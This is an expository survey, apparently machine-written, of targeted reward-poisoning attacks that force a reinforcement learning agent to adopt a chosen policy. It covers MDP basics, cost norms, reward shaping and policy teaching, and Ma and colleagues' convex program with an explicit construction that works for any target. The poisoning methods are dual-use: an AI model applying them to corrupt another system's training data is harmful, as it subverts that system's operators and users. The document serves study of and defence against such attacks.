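# Minimal reward-poisoning attacks that force a reinforcement learning agent to adopt a chosen target policy

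## Markov decision processes, target policies and what the attacker pays

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The agent receives a reward after each action and gradually comes to prefer the actions that bring the highest total. Anyone who can alter the rewards during training can therefore alter what the agent learns. Researchers call this reward poisoning. In a targeted attack, the attacker first chooses a complete rule of behaviour, called the target policy, then looks for the smallest change to the rewards that will make the agent adopt it.

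Reward poisoning is a most natural concern where rewards come from the public. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) give the example of recommendation systems, whose rewards are often clicks, purchases or viewing time, all of which users can manipulate. Most of the theory, though, is about optimisation, specifically how small the change to the rewards can be and whether a small enough change exists.

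### The environment

The standard model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual version, which has a finite set of states $s$, a finite set of actions $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability that the next state is $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

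A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is called the effective horizon because it indicates how far ahead rewards still matter.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy $\pi$ names a single action $\pi(s)$ for each state, and every MDP of this kind has at least one deterministic policy that is optimal from all states at once. Two quantities describe how good a policy is. Its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted total of rewards from state $s$ onwards. Its Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total for an agent that first takes action $a$, whatever the policy recommends, and follows $\pi$ from then on. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

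$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)).$$

For the best policy, whose value is written $V^*$, the value of a state is the highest Q-value available there (the bracket below is the Q-value of action $a$):

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

This equation has exactly one solution. An agent can find it by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, because each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The agent then acts optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

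*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses an example with two states, A and B. In either state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the other state for a reward of 0. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Staying forever is worth 10, while moving once and then staying is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Staying is therefore the best action in both states, by 1.

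One more quantity turns up in nearly every cost bound. The occupancy $\mu^\pi(s)$ is the share of time that a policy spends in state $s$, with later visits discounted:

$$\mu^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t = s).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. An agent that starts in A and moves at every step has occupancy of about 0.53 in A and 0.47 in B, because it visits A first. A policy's expected return is the occupancy-weighted average of its rewards, divided by $1-\gamma$, so changing the reward in a state that the policy rarely visits has little effect on its return.

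*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) also treats the case $\gamma = 1$, where the agent maximises its average reward per step and occupancy is the long-run fraction of time in each state. Other papers drop discounting and divide the agent's experience into episodes of a fixed number of steps.

### The attacker's problem

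The attacker starts with the original rewards $\bar r$ and a target policy $\pi^\dagger$, which is usually not the best policy under $\bar r$. The aim is to find new rewards $r$, as close to the old ones as possible, under which the agent's best policy is $\pi^\dagger$ and no other. The states, the actions and the transitions stay as they were. Written as a program:

$$\min_{r}\ \|r - \bar r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \{\pi^\dagger\} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \big(\text{return of } \pi \text{ under } r, \text{ as the agent reckons it}\big).$$

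The braces mean that the set of best policies contains $\pi^\dagger$ alone. One optimisation sits inside another here: the attacker minimises over rewards, but to judge any candidate $r$ must work out which policy the agent would settle on. The Bellman equations simplify the inner problem. The target is the unique best policy exactly when, in every state, its action has a strictly higher Q-value than each alternative:

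$$Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) > Q(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and every } a \neq \pi^\dagger(s).$$

The attacker requires the target policy to be the only optimal one, because if another policy is equally good, the agent may adopt that one instead and the attack fails. The target must therefore be deterministic. A policy that randomises between two actions can be optimal only if both are equally good, and in that case always taking one of them is optimal too.

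With strict inequalities, a smallest successful attack may not exist. In the two-state example, let the target be to move in both states, and let the attacker lower both rewards for staying by $x$ and raise both rewards for moving by $x$. Moving then beats staying by $2x - 1$, so the two tie at $x = 0.5$ and the attack works for any larger $x$. There is no smallest such $x$, and so no smallest successful attack. In general, strict inequalities define an open set, which excludes its boundary. Because the attacker is trying to stay as close as possible to the original rewards, the minimum would lie on that boundary and so may not be attainable.

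Ma and colleagues therefore fix a margin $\varepsilon > 0$ and replace the strict inequality by

$$Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \varepsilon.$$

The boundary now belongs to the set and the minimum exists. With $\varepsilon = 1$ their attack on the two-state example sets $x = 1$, which swaps the rewards: staying earns 0 and moving earns 1. The Q-values swap as well, to 9 and 10. The margin has a price, since $x$ has to be $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ where anything above one half would have done. It also has a use beyond the technicality, because an agent that stops at a nearly optimal policy could otherwise stop at something other than the target. (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues place their margin between the overall scores of policies, so an $\varepsilon$ in one paper is not comparable with an $\varepsilon$ in the other.)

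### Agents and attackers

How the attacker changes the rewards depends on how the agent learns. A batch learner works from a fixed data set of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The learner that Ma and colleagues attack estimates the transition probabilities from observed frequencies and each reward from the average of its recorded values, then computes the best policy for the estimated MDP. The attacker edits the recorded rewards before the learner makes these estimates. A planning agent receives the whole MDP and computes its best policy directly, so the attacker replaces the reward function before the agent plans.

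An online learner knows neither the rewards nor the transitions and learns while acting, so the attacker has to change each reward before the agent receives it, without knowing what the agent will do next. Zhang and colleagues consider the batch problem easier because the attacker sees all the data at once. The attacker's goal is also harder to define for an online learner, which may never settle on one policy. Rakhsha and colleagues measure success against an online learner by the fraction of steps on which the agent's action differs from the target policy's.

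Guarantees for attacks on online learners usually assume that the agent is a no-regret learner. Regret is the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the agent did earn, and a no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. Such an agent reliably finds the best policy for whatever rewards it receives, including false ones. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent's efficiency works against it under attack.

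The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the learning system, a black-box attacker as one with little or none, and a gray-box attacker as anything in between. Work on reward poisoning uses these terms more loosely, because an attacker may know about the environment, the learner, or both. The white-box attacker of Zhang and colleagues knows both, and can read the agent's current Q-value estimates at every step. In the 2020 work of Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, the attacker knows the original MDP but not the agent's algorithm. That would be gray-box by NIST's definition, but the 2021 paper by Rakhsha and colleagues calls it white-box. The black-box attacker in that later paper starts with no knowledge of the rewards, the transitions or the algorithm. It assumes only that the agents learn efficiently, and it observes their states, actions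 and rewards. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) also limit the attacker's memory and computing power, so that it can't learn much from what it observes. Their attacker tries to make the agent learn any policy that performs badly, rather than a specific target policy.

All of these are attacks on training. Much of the earlier security research on reinforcement learning dealt with test-time attacks, in which the attacker disturbs what a trained agent observes. In Ma and colleagues' example from the game of Pong, an attacker can alter a few pixels so that the agent misreads the position and moves the paddle down when it should go up. The harm stops when the interference stops because the policy hasn't changed, whereas a poisoned policy stays wrong after the attacker has gone. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing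 Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count rewards as one of five points of attack, along with observations, actions, the environment and the policy.

Agents that keep learning after deployment can be poisoned at test time. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies agents that adapt to a new task by reading a record of their recent steps. An attacker who corrupts the rewards in that record is poisoning the data the agent learns from, even though ordinary training is over. The attacker in that paper aims only to reduce the agent's return, not to force a particular policy.

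### Measuring the change

The double bars in the attacker's program denote the size of the change to the rewards, which the literature measures in four ways. Let $\delta_i$ be the change to the $i$-th reward. The last column gives the value of each measure for the attack on the two-state example, which changes four rewards by 1 each.

| Measure | Definition | What it counts | Two-state attack |
|---|---|---|---|
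| $\ell_1$ | $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | The total amount of change | 4 |
| $\ell_2$ | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | Overall size, with large single changes weighing more | 2 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | The largest single change | 1 |
| $\ell_0$ | number of $i$ with $\delta_i \neq 0$ | How many rewards the attacker touches | 4 |

Strictly speaking, $\ell_0$ is not a norm, because it stays the same when every change is doubled. Changing half as many rewards by twice as much each gives the same $\ell_1$ norm but larger $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, so the choice of measure affects which attack is minimal.

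What the index $i$ runs over matters just as much. It runs over state-action pairs for a planning agent, recorded data items for a batch learner, and time steps for an online learner. Suppose the attacker shifts the reward for a single state-action pair by 1, and the pair occurs 100 times in the data. If $i$ runs over pairs, the cost is 1 under every measure. If it runs over data items, the cost is 100 under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$, 10 under $\ell_2$, and still 1 under $\ell_\infty$. Costs from different papers are hard to compare without knowing what $i$ runs over in each.

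Rakhsha and colleagues regard $\ell_\infty$ as the natural measure of attack cost for a planning agent and $\ell_1$ over time for an online learner, where the cost keeps accumulating. Xu and colleagues use two budgets, the number of corrupted steps ($\ell_0$) and the largest change at any step ($\ell_\infty$). The 2021 paper by Rakhsha and colleagues adds to the cost of changing rewards a fixed penalty for each step on which the agent departs from the target policy. Zhang and colleagues cap each reward change and use "attack cost" to mean the number of rounds before the agent complies.

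### Three meanings of "feasible"

Ma and colleagues prove that their program is "always feasible" for any target policy, meaning that some set of rewards makes the target uniquely best with the required margin. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) contains the same result for a planning agent. When the attacker can set each reward freely, the result holds because every table of Q-values corresponds to some reward function. The attacker can therefore choose a table that favours the target and work backwards to the rewards. The result puts no limit on how large the changes may have to be.

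Zhang and colleagues study an online agent that keeps a table of estimated Q-values, and an attacker who can change each reward by at most a fixed amount $\Delta$. They call an attack feasible if the expected number of rounds in which the agent's table is inconsistent with the target policy is finite. Under such a limit, some target policies have no feasible attack.

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, call an MDP "attackable" for a given target policy if, against any no-regret learner, some attack makes the agent follow the target in all but a vanishing fraction of $T$ episodes, while the total $\ell_1$ size of the reward changes grows more slowly than $T$. The agent must comply with high probability, but only in the states that the target policy visits.

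The two-state example shows how much these assessments can differ. Ma and colleagues solve the program and find that the target of always moving is feasible at an $\ell_2$ cost of 2. Under the bounds of Zhang and colleagues, the same target would be infeasible against their Q-learning agent if the attacker could change each reward by at most 0.04. If an attacker fed the swapped rewards to an online learner, it would have to change a reward of 0 to 1 each time the agent moved as intended, so the total change would grow in proportion to training time. To meet the standard of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, the attacker would need a different set of false rewards that leaves the true rewards unchanged while the agent follows the target policy.

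## Reward shaping and policy teaching, 1999 to 2009

Researchers changed rewards to steer learning agents well before anyone treated such changes as an attack. In reward shaping, a designer adds extra rewards to help an agent learn a task faster, usually because the task's own rewards come too rarely to give much guidance. The agent may end up pursuing the extra rewards instead of the task. This happened in 1998 when Randløv and Alstrøm taught an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

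### Reward changes that leave the policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward and identified a form that avoids them. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state, and adds the following to the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

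The agent pays the potential of the state it leaves and receives the discounted potential of the state it enters. Over a long run, these payments cancel. Each state's potential comes in with a plus sign on arrival and goes out with a minus sign on departure, so only the first payment survives:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The sum depends on where the agent starts and on nothing it does afterwards. For every policy $\pi$, the new Q-values are therefore

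$$Q_{\text{new}}^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

All actions in a state lose the same amount, so the best action remains the best, and by the same margin as before.

The reward changes themselves can be very large. In the two-state example, let the potential be 100 in A and 0 in B.

| State and action | Original reward | New reward | Original Q-value | New Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 1 | −9 | 10 | −90 |
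| A, move | 0 | −100 | 9 | −91 |
| B, stay | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B, move | 0 | 90 | 9 | 9 |

Moving from B to A now earns 90, while staying in B earns 1. Staying is still better, because an agent in A must either lose 9 at every step or lose 100 to leave. One reward has changed by 100 without changing the policy, although changes of 1 were enough to reverse it in the attack described earlier, so the size of a reward change is a poor guide to its effect on the agent.

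Ng and colleagues also proved that any addition other than a potential difference will change the best policy for some choice of transitions and rewards. Many such additions are still harmless in a particular MDP. For example, if the reward for moving from A is raised by 0.3, staying there is still better by 0.7.

Wiewiora later showed, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that an agent receiving the shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives the ordinary rewards but starts with its Q-value estimates raised by $\Phi$. Shaping therefore changes the agent's starting point without changing which policy is optimal.

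An attacker can use potentials to choose among equivalent attacks. The earlier attack swapped the rewards, so staying earned 0 and moving earned 1. A constant potential of 10 subtracts 1 from every reward, since $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$. Staying then earns −1 and moving earns 0, which is its true reward. Moving still beats staying by 1, and the $\ell_1$ cost is still 4, but the $\ell_\infty$ cost rises from 1 to 2. In return, the attacker no longer has to falsify the rewards the agent collects while following the target policy.

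### All the rewards that make a policy optimal

In reward shaping, the designer starts from a reward function and looks for others with the same optimal policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead started from a policy and characterised all the reward functions under which it is optimal. They wanted to infer an expert's goals from the expert's behaviour, a task known as inverse reinforcement learning.

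In their basic setting, the reward depends only on the state. Let the vector $R$ list the rewards, let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows $\pi$, and let $P_a$ be the matrix when it takes action $a$ everywhere. The Bellman equation $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$ gives

$$V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R.$$

The policy is optimal if no single departure from it improves the return. The agent receives $R(s)$ whichever action it takes, so that term drops out of the comparison, and the condition becomes $P_\pi V \ge P_a V$ in every state. Substituting for $V$ gives

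$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Once the policy and the transitions are given, everything to the left of $R$ is a table of constants. Each row is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards. Rewards that depend on actions as well lead to linear inequalities by the same route. In the two-state example, suppose the policy is to move in both states, and write $m_A, m_B$ for the rewards for moving and $k_A, k_B$ for the rewards for staying. The whole set of suitable rewards is

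$$0.53\,m_A + 0.47\,m_B \ge k_A, \qquad 0.47\,m_A + 0.53\,m_B \ge k_B.$$

The weights are the occupancies of the agent that always moves. Staying once in A delays everything that follows by one step, so it is worthwhile only if the reward for staying exceeds the policy's average reward from A.

This description makes the attacker's problem tractable. An MDP with 20 states and 5 actions has $5^{20}$ deterministic policies, about 95 trillion, and a naive attacker would have to check that the target beats all the others. With the inequalities, the attacker needs to check only 80 conditions, one for each alternative action in each state. The rewards that satisfy them form a convex set, so a search for the point nearest to the original rewards can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. With $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ distance, the search is a linear program, which standard software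 solves quickly even at large sizes.

These inequalities allow ties. For example, a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them for every policy. Replacing the zero on the right-hand side with a margin $\varepsilon$ again excludes such cases.

### Teaching with limited incentives

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, used these inequalities to change an agent's behaviour. In their model, an "interested party", such as a teacher with gold stars or a shop with discounts, wants an agent to follow a particular policy but can't impose it. The party can only attach incentives $\Delta(s)$ to states, and the agent then plans for $R + \Delta$. Incentives can't be negative, and their expected discounted total under the target policy must stay within a budget $D_{\max}$.

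When the party knows the agent's rewards, the cheapest way to teach the target $\pi^\dagger$ is a linear program. Here $V_\Delta$ is the expected discounted total of the incentives that an agent following the target collects:

$$\min_{\Delta \ge 0}\ V_\Delta(\text{start}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad (P_{\pi^\dagger} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{\pi^\dagger})^{-1}(R + \Delta) \ge \varepsilon, \quad V_\Delta(\text{start}) \le D_{\max}.$$

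The first constraint applies to every action $a$ other than the target's. Its $\varepsilon$ is the margin in the expected value of the next state, so the margin in Q-values is $\gamma\varepsilon$.

This program can fail even with an unlimited budget. If rewards depend only on the state, no choice of rewards can make staying strictly best in both states of the two-state example, because staying in A would require A to be more valuable than B, and staying in B would require the opposite. Zhang and Parkes point out that this obstacle disappears when rewards can depend on actions, since the party can then reward only the target policy's actions.

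Often the interested party doesn't have a particular policy in mind. A teacher, for example, may approve of many study methods without knowing which ones the available gold stars can get a student to adopt. Zhang and Parkes (2008) addressed this case in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*. They gave the party its own reward function and looked for incentives, within the available limit, that lead the agent to the policy most valuable to the party.

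That small change makes the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof encodes the knapsack problem as an MDP. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. In the MDP, the agent decides whether to take each item in turn. Taking an item reduces the agent's reward by the item's weight and gives the interested party the item's value, after an adjustment for discounting. The agent takes an item only if the party compensates it, so the party must find the most valuable set of items it can compensate the agent for with a budget equal to the weight limit.

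Having to choose the policy makes the problem harder. An attacker with one target policy avoids this difficulty, because the matrix $P_{\pi^\dagger}$ is then constant and the problem is a linear program. When the policy is itself a variable, each state requires a yes-or-no decision about each action, and the linear program becomes a mixed integer program, in which some variables must be 0 or 1. On a desktop computer of the time, Zhang and Parkes solved instances with 16 states in about 20 seconds and instances with 20 states in four to seven minutes. Solution time appeared to grow exponentially with the number of states. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues later studied how to teach an agent any policy in an acceptable set, in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*.

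### Learning what the agent wants

The interested party usually does not know the agent's rewards and cannot determine them just by watching the agent in an unchanged environment. A policy that is optimal for $R$ is also optimal for $100R$, but an agent with rewards $100R$ needs incentives a hundred times as large. Zhang and Parkes give the example of a buyer who is offered five dollars off a car.

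Their solution is to make offers and learn from the responses:

1. The party observes the agent's current policy and writes down the inequalities that the agent's rewards must satisfy.
2. It picks a guess $\hat R$ that satisfies them and computes incentives that would teach the target to an agent with those rewards.
3. It offers the incentives. If the agent adopts the target, the party stops, even if the guess was wrong.
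4. Otherwise the agent adopts some other policy $\pi'$. This policy must be optimal for the true rewards plus the incentives, which gives a new set of inequalities. The guess violates them, so the party discards it and returns to step 2.

The margin guarantees that the process ends. Because the incentives would have made the target best by a clear margin under the guessed rewards $\hat R$, they would also have worked for any rewards close to $\hat R$. A refusal therefore rules out a small cube around $\hat R$. Zhang and Parkes count cubes with side length $\delta = \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, and only finitely many fit into the space of possible rewards.

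The count is finite but can be very large. It is about $(R_{\max}/\delta)^{|S|}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $|S|$ is the number of states. For 10 states, rewards of up to 2, $\gamma = 0.7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is roughly $5 \times 10^{29}$.

A better choice of guess reduces the bound enormously. Suppose the party always picks the centroid (the centre of mass) of the rewards it has not yet excluded. By a theorem of Grünbaum from 1960, any flat cut through the centroid of a convex set leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume, about 37%, on each side. Every refusal then removes at least that share, and the number of rounds is at most

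$$|S|\,\log_b\frac{R_{\max}}{\delta}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{1-1/e} \approx 1.58.$$

In the example, that is about 150 rounds. Computing the exact centroid is intractable, but the average of a modest number of random points works nearly as well. Using this average, the party can compute each guess in polynomial time and keep the logarithmic bound with a probability as close to 1 as it likes. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) presented these results for fixed targets in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*. They also extended the method to targets that specify only part of a policy and to parties that see only part of the agent's behaviour.

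When the party wants the most valuable policy, the algorithm must keep searching even after the agent complies, because another offer might achieve more. It stops only when no remaining guess could yield an improvement larger than a chosen tolerance. It still finishes in a finite number of rounds, but the proven bound on that number is linear in the size of the search space, whereas the bound for a fixed target is logarithmic.

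In simulations, both versions needed far fewer rounds than their bounds allow. Zhang and Parkes replaced the centroid with a rule that needs less computation, picking a guess and an offer that each satisfy their inequalities by the widest possible margin. With a fixed target, an advertiser trying to influence the links on a publisher's website needed about 10 rounds on average for MDPs of up to 100 states. In the value-based experiments, parents tried to persuade a child to come home from school, preferably without stopping at the park, and the average was below 7 rounds for every size tested. The publishers and children were programs that planned perfectly and had fixed preferences, so these results are weak evidence of how quickly a real person would respond.

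The simulated agents also responded to each offer without considering how their response might affect later offers. A strategic agent might resist to get larger incentives. In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang, Chen and Parkes argue that such resistance needn't prevent teaching when the party offering incentives cares only about reaching its target and the agent prefers any incentives to none. An agent that resists for too long risks the party giving up, and a sufficiently patient agent values future incentives enough to comply eventually.

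### Teaching and attacking

The linear program for a fixed target does not depend on whether the agent benefits, so an attacker can use it with the same constraint that makes the target optimal. Rakhsha and colleagues list the policy-teaching papers of 2008 and 2009 among earlier studies of reward poisoning, and describe poisoning as machine teaching in which the teacher is an adversary. Ma and colleagues make the same point about agents that learn from demonstrations, calling teaching and attacking "mathematically equivalent". Reward shaping also changes the rewards, but it aims to reach the existing best policy sooner.

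Zhang, Chen and Parkes connect teaching with known rewards to inverse optimisation, a problem from outside reinforcement learning. The aim is to find the smallest change to an optimisation problem's costs that makes a chosen solution optimal. The attacker has the same aim, but changes rewards instead of costs.

Policy teaching and reward poisoning differ in what each party may do and what it tries to minimize. A teacher gives the agent real incentives and can't fine it, so the natural quantity to minimize is the amount the agent collects. An attacker can lower rewards as easily as raise them and worries about detection, so it would naturally minimize the size of the distortion.

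In the two-state example, banning fines raises the teacher's total discounted payment from 0 to 20. Without fines, a teacher who can pay for individual actions must add 2 to the reward for each move to make the agent always move with a Q-value margin of 1. If the teacher could instead fine the agent 2 for staying, the agent would always move and never incur the fine.

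## Poisoning a fixed batch of data: the convex program and the choice of norm, 2019

Zhang and Parkes studied an agent that knew its own rewards and changed its plans when someone added incentives. In 2019, Ma and colleagues studied a learner that learns only from a data set. The conditions that make a target policy optimal are still linear inequalities, but the attacker now changes individual records, so the size of the change needed depends on how often each action appears in the data.

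### The learner and the attacker

Let $T$ be the number of records in the data set, and $n(s,a)$ the number in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$. The learner begins by estimating an MDP:

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a) = \frac{\text{number of these records that lead to } s'}{n(s,a)}, \qquad \hat R(s,a) = \frac{1}{n(s,a)}\sum_{t:\,(s_t,a_t)=(s,a)} r_t.$$

It then computes the best policy for the estimated MDP. Ma and colleagues call this a tabular certainty-equivalence learner, "tabular" because it keeps a separate entry for each state-action pair and "certainty-equivalence" because it treats its estimates as exact. Both formulas divide by $n(s,a)$, so every pair must appear in the data at least once.

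The attacker has the whole data set and knows how the learner makes its estimates. It may replace the recorded rewards with any numbers, but it does not change the states or actions. Since the transition estimates $\hat P$ do not depend on the rewards, the attacker can compute them in advance and treat them as constants.

With $r^0$ for the original list of rewards and $r$ for the poisoned one, the attacker's problem is

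$$\min_{r}\ \|r-r^0\|_\alpha \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat R = \arg\min_R \sum_{t}\big(r_t - R(s_t,a_t)\big)^2, \quad \{\pi^\dagger\} = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\hat P}\Big[\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\gamma^\tau \hat R(s_\tau,\pi(s_\tau))\Big].$$

The attacker chooses a number $\alpha \ge 1$, which fixes the norm $\|\delta\|_\alpha = (\sum_t|\delta_t|^\alpha)^{1/\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1, 2 or infinity gives the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. Both constraints are themselves optimisation problems, which the learner solves after the attacker acts. Such bi-level problems are often hard to solve.

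### From two levels to one

Here the difficulty disappears. The learner's first problem has a simple solution, the average, and an average is linear in the recorded rewards. The second problem is less obliging because the Bellman equation for the best policy contains a maximum over actions, and an equation with a maximum in it generally describes a set that isn't convex. But the attacker knows which action is supposed to attain the maximum. It can therefore write the target's action into the equation and add a condition that makes this action the best:

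$$Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s'))\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a) \quad\text{for every } s, a,$$

$$Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and every } a\neq\pi^\dagger(s).$$

The first line alone defines the Q-values of an agent that follows the target policy, however bad that policy is. The second line requires the target action's Q-value in every state to exceed that of any other action by at least $\varepsilon$. Together, they force $Q$ to be the optimal Q-table for the poisoned rewards.

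All the constraints are now linear in the unknowns $r$, $\hat R$ and $Q$, and the objective is a norm, so the program is convex. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10,000 records, it has 10,200 unknowns, 200 equations and 80 inequalities, which standard software can easily solve.

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give the standard way to turn $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ objectives into linear programs. For $\ell_\infty$, one minimises a single limit $y$ subject to $-y \le \delta_t \le y$ for every change $\delta_t$. For $\ell_1$, each change gets its own limit $y_t$, and one minimises the sum of the limits. With $\ell_2$, minimising the sum of squares gives a quadratic program. The number of altered records ($\ell_0$) can't be reformulated in this way because it isn't convex.

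### Why the program always has a solution

A reviewer of the paper by Ma and colleagues thought it "pretty obvious" that full control of the rewards gives full control of the policy. The proof is short. It uses a one-to-one correspondence between reward tables and Q-tables, and it produces an explicit attack.

In one direction, every reward table has exactly one optimal Q-table, because the Bellman equation has exactly one solution. In the other direction, rearranging the Bellman equation gives

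$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a).$$

This formula works for any table of numbers at all. Every table is the optimal Q-table of some reward function, so the attacker can write down a convenient one and compute the rewards that go with it. Ma and colleagues give each of the target's actions a Q-value of $\varepsilon$ and every other action a Q-value of 0. The margin condition holds, the best Q-value in every state is $\varepsilon$, and the formula gives

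$$\hat R(s,a) = \begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon & \text{if } a = \pi^\dagger(s),\\ -\gamma\,\varepsilon & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attacker replaces each recorded reward with the value chosen for its state-action pair, so the learner's average for each pair equals that value. This works for any target policy, transitions and margin.

Such an attack discards the original rewards, so it can change them far more than necessary. The proof also assumes that the attacker can set the reward of each pair separately and without limit. The attacker loses that freedom if each change is capped or if rewards must be linear in a few shared features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that some targets then become impossible to force with small changes to the rewards.

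The requirement that every pair appear in the data also matters. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the batch attack to several agents that learn from shared data. They proved that if even one combination of time step, state and joint action is missing, the attacker's problem has no solution for some learners. This is probably because a learner may assume a high reward for an action it has never seen, and the attacker has no record of that action to edit.

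### Spreading the change over repeated records

The learner uses only the average reward for each state-action pair. Suppose a pair has four records and the attacker wants to lower its average by 1. The attacker must remove 4 in total, and the learner's estimate is the same however the attacker divides it. Removing 1 from each record is a change of size 4 in the $\ell_1$ norm, 2 in $\ell_2$ and 1 in $\ell_\infty$, while removing 4 from a single record is a change of size 4 in all three.

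Replacing a group of changes with their average never increases any of these norms. Ma and colleagues use this fact to prove that some optimal attack shifts all rewards for the same state-action pair by the same amount. They take any optimal attack, choose a pair, and replace the change to each of its rewards with the average change for that pair. The learner's estimates stay the same, so the attack still works, and the norm of the changes does not increase. Repeating this for every pair produces an optimal attack of the required form.

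Under $\ell_2$, averaging the changes to a pair's records strictly reduces the norm unless the changes were already equal, so every optimal attack changes those records equally. Under $\ell_1$, other attacks are also optimal. An attacker who wants to alter as few records as possible can put the entire change for a pair into one record without increasing the $\ell_1$ norm, although that record may then look odd.

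If $\psi(s,a)$ is the common shift for a pair, the cost of an equal-shift attack is

$$\|r-r^0\|_\alpha = \Big(\sum_{s,a} n(s,a)\,|\psi(s,a)|^\alpha\Big)^{1/\alpha},$$

or simply the largest $|\psi(s,a)|$ when $\alpha$ is infinite. The attacker therefore needs to choose only one number for each state-action pair, however many records there are. The counts $n(s,a)$ act as prices, except under $\ell_\infty$, where they make no difference.

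### Bounds on the cost

Ma and colleagues also estimate the cost without solving the program. Let $Q^0$ be the optimal Q-table for the MDP that the learner would estimate from the clean data. For each state, they compute how far the target's action falls short of leading every alternative by $\varepsilon$, then take the largest shortfall:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \max_{s,\;a\neq\pi^\dagger(s)}\Big[\varepsilon - \big(Q^0(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) - Q^0(s,a)\big)\Big]_+.$$

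The subscript $+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. If $\Delta(\varepsilon) = 0$, the target already wins everywhere by the required margin and the attacker need not do anything. Let $n_{\min}$ be the smallest number of records for any state-action pair. The cheapest attack $r^*$ satisfies

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}^{1/\alpha}\ \le\ \|r^*-r^0\|_\alpha\ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\,T^{1/\alpha}.$$

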